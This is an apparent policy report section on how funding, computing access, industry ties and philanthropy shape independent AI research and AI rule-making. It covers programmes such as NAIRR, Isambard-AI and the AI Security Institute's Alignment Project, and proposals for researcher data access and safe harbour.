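The most obvious shortage is computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Institutions with more computing power tend to produce more papers and citations, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), but some highly cited work still comes from those with little.

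More chips would not give academics access to a closed model or to what its developer knows about it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that companies hold the user logs, incident reports and internal test results. Companies also hire many of the people who could interpret them. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) cite earlier research which found that about a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions moved to industry.

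Companies also fund many of the researchers who stay. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back researchers who already sincerely agree with them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this industrial selection in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Suppose ten honest scientists study whether a product is harmful, and their methods lead three of them to doubt that it is. If the company funds those three, they publish more, win promotion and train more students, and the field becomes more doubtful of the harm although nobody has lied.

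### How much AI research does industry pay for?

Recent studies give very different figures because they count different things. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of AI conference papers for company funding. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked up each author's recent history. Strauss and colleagues compared papers by employees of five AI companies with papers from six American universities.

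| Study | Sample | What counted as industry | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at 10 AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company funding acknowledged in the paper | 10% of papers |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) | 295 social media papers in seven leading journals | An author's recent funding from, work with or job at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | 49% of papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Authors employed by a developer | 30% of papers, 60% of citations |

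The 10% figure is a minimum. Gnewuch and Ruas counted authors who work for companies only if the paper also acknowledged company money, their database lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and their data end in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers, far more than industry did. But 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Better computing or better researchers could explain that gap as easily as the companies' influence could.

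The social media study is less directly relevant to frontier AI, but it shows how many industry ties acknowledgements can leave out. Readers could have identified an industry tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Among papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules covered. The ties were also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of the total years of company support.

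The 2026 study defined industry ties broadly, so a paper about Facebook counted if one author had recently written something with a Microsoft employee. A tie is also not evidence of bias. Still, the study found that industry-tied papers were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies steering attention towards users would produce this pattern, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove that funding caused it.

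The 2025 article better illustrates how results can tilt without fraud. In an early study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a 10% probability of arising by chance. A later study by Meta and academics tested whether leaving Facebook before the 2020 election changed how people voted. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump, with a 1.5% probability of arising by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, that probability rose to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the researchers were probably right to be strict in the later study. But a reader who compares the two papers would see a benefit to well-being in one and no effect on votes in the other, partly because the researchers used different standards.

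Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that Meta lists more than 1,000 people it has funded, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge its funding. These numbers are hard to compare because the first counts people and the second counts papers. A funded student may publish nothing, and a funded professor may publish ten papers.

The companies' share of citations may be the most important figure for frontier rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art testing, and drafters who look up what that involves will mostly find methods that developers wrote about first.

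More money for universities would not automatically fill the gaps. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Academics were neglecting these subjects almost as much as the companies, perhaps because they could not get the data.

### Public computing programmes

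The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The NSF, the US science funding agency, says its pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024. The first 35 included work on AI safety, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Other projects have little to do with safety, such as one highlighted in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* that trains a model to recognise agricultural pests.

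UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, equivalent to the centre's whole five-year award about every three days, according to figures from The Information compiled by Epoch AI, a research group.

This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The award pays for running and coordinating the resource, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Federal agencies and more than 25 private partners supply the computing. Those partners have included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers have donated part of this public alternative. There is no sign that they have used their donations to block an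 unwelcome project, but a researcher who relies on a company's free credits to test its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Britain has put more public money into computers. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced AI chips. When Isambard-AI opened in July 2025, xAI's main data centre had about 200,000. The government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The EU and its member states are spending about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 on supercomputers and "AI factories", which offer computing time and advice. Researchers can apply to use the factories, but they are mainly meant to help start-ups and small companies build products. More European AI companies would not necessarily mean more people who can check a developer's claims.

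Well-equipped universities may also get most of the benefit. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on earlier national systems between 2014 and 2023. This imbalance matters less for rule-making than for fairness between universities, because officials need only a few people who can answer their questions, wherever those people work.

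### Grants for safety research

Governments have also paid for safety research directly. In 2023 the NSF and the foundation Open Philanthropy began a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million for research on AI's risks to society, and it gave the first 20 projects up to £200,000 each. Its larger Alignment Project, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, started with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced awards to 60 projects.

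Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A government institute runs the competition, which is much better than letting each company choose its own grantees because it makes industrial selection harder. But some of the money still depends on developers, who could decline to contribute again if the results embarrassed them.

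Public funders also have preferences, and recent American governments have differed sharply over research on misinformation. Federal agencies spent $267 million on grants for it during the four years of the Biden administration, and later cut much of this work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare that sum with Meta's research and development budget of $43.8 billion for 2024 alone. Most of Meta's budget pays for building products, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much Meta spends on studying harm, which the company does not have to disclose.

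Research is also slow. The average project in the survey on computing resources took over five months, while participants in the EU code had less than four weeks to comment on the second draft. Someone who started a five-month experiment when that draft appeared would have finished after the chairs published the third. Grants therefore help most when funders can predict a year or more in advance which questions will be disputed, such as the cost of an external evaluation.

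### Access and legal protection

A well-funded researcher can still lose access to a model, or face a lawsuit, for trying to break its safeguards. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. The EU code now contains a version of this promise for signatories' outside evaluators. American researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought the real obstacle to the research was companies' control over their own services rather than that law.

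Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records of how people use deployed models and what goes wrong. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that shared records would get some protection from liability, since the same records could be used against them in court. The proposal would cost the public very little compared with a supercomputer, but the liability protection might make it harder for some injured users to win compensation.

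Social media research suggests that voluntary access is not enough. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data that lacked nearly half of the users with identifiable political preferences. They had published several papers before the omission was discovered. Nothing indicates that Meta did this deliberately, but the researchers had no other source to check the data against.

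The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. No equivalent right covers frontier models in general, so outside researchers mostly depend on the access that companies offer.

### Paying people to attend and draft

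Computing time does not help campaigners who cannot afford to travel to standards meetings. The European Commission funds the organisations that have a guaranteed place in standard-setting, and says it also offers grants for outside experts from civil society, universities and small companies. It also pays for StandICT, which gives individual experts short fellowships and budgeted about €3 million for them in its current phase.

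The Commission says its efforts brought in clearly more civil society experts than is usual for a product safety law, though it gave no figures. This is evidence that more experts attended, but it does not show that they changed a standard. Some recipients of StandICT money also come from small companies with their own commercial interests.

Paying for participation is cheap. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 13 civil society members on the European AI standards committee. If each cost €80,000 a year, the EU could employ all of them full-time for about €1 million a year, less than half a percent of the price of Isambard-AI. They would still lack private knowledge of frontier models, but many disputes over AI rules have been about definitions, legal scope and value judgements. A person with enough time to read every draft can make a good argument about these without any computing power.

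### The debate over philanthropy

Foundations fund much of the research and policy work that governments do not. The largest funder of work on AI risk has been Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was the main early backer of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some government posts would stay empty without such support. One academic told Wei and colleagues that a number of them have no public funding or require outside money.

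Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 said these fellows brought their funders' priorities into government, especially a focus on future catastrophes over present harms such as discrimination. They also worried that licensing rules meant to prevent catastrophes would protect the leading developers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so this money was not completely separate from the industry. Horizon answered that its donors do not choose fellows or direct their work.

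Such a firewall stops a donor from dictating a memo. It does much less to stop a foundation, or a company, from choosing to fund organisations that already share its concerns and then leaving them alone. Disclosure helps readers allow for this only if it is specific. Wei and colleagues' study of capture, whose lead author was a fellow at the think tank RAND, acknowledges "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming the donors.

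Foundations and developers are still very different funders. A foundation that wants compulsory testing may be wrong about its value, but it does not usually have to pay for the tests or lose sales when they delay a release. Foundations also fund people who disagree with each other. The Omidyar Network and two other foundations funded Strauss and colleagues, who criticise the attention that AI companies give to existential risk. Without foundations, there would be less independent evidence about industry influence.

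### Has any of this money changed a rule?

The closest case involves philanthropy. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. But RAND's chief executive had recently worked in Biden's White House, and officials might have asked for his advice regardless of who funded RAND. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

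California's SB 53 is better evidence that outside experts can influence a law, since its sponsor added duties that drew on the state working group's report. However, the report cannot be credited to any grant programme, so the law is poor evidence about funding. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but left the funding to legislators.

In California, groups that represent customers of energy and other utilities can recover the cost of their lawyers and experts, but only if the state's utilities commission finds that they made a "substantial contribution" to its decision. The commission has to explain which of their arguments it used, and a government could keep better records by doing the same. Small groups must pay first and may get nothing back, which would exclude many charities unless they could get an advance.

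The EU could run a fairer test with StandICT. If more qualified people apply than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how many changes the funded and unfunded applicants later get into the standards. Working groups already record their decision on each comment, but those records are not public.
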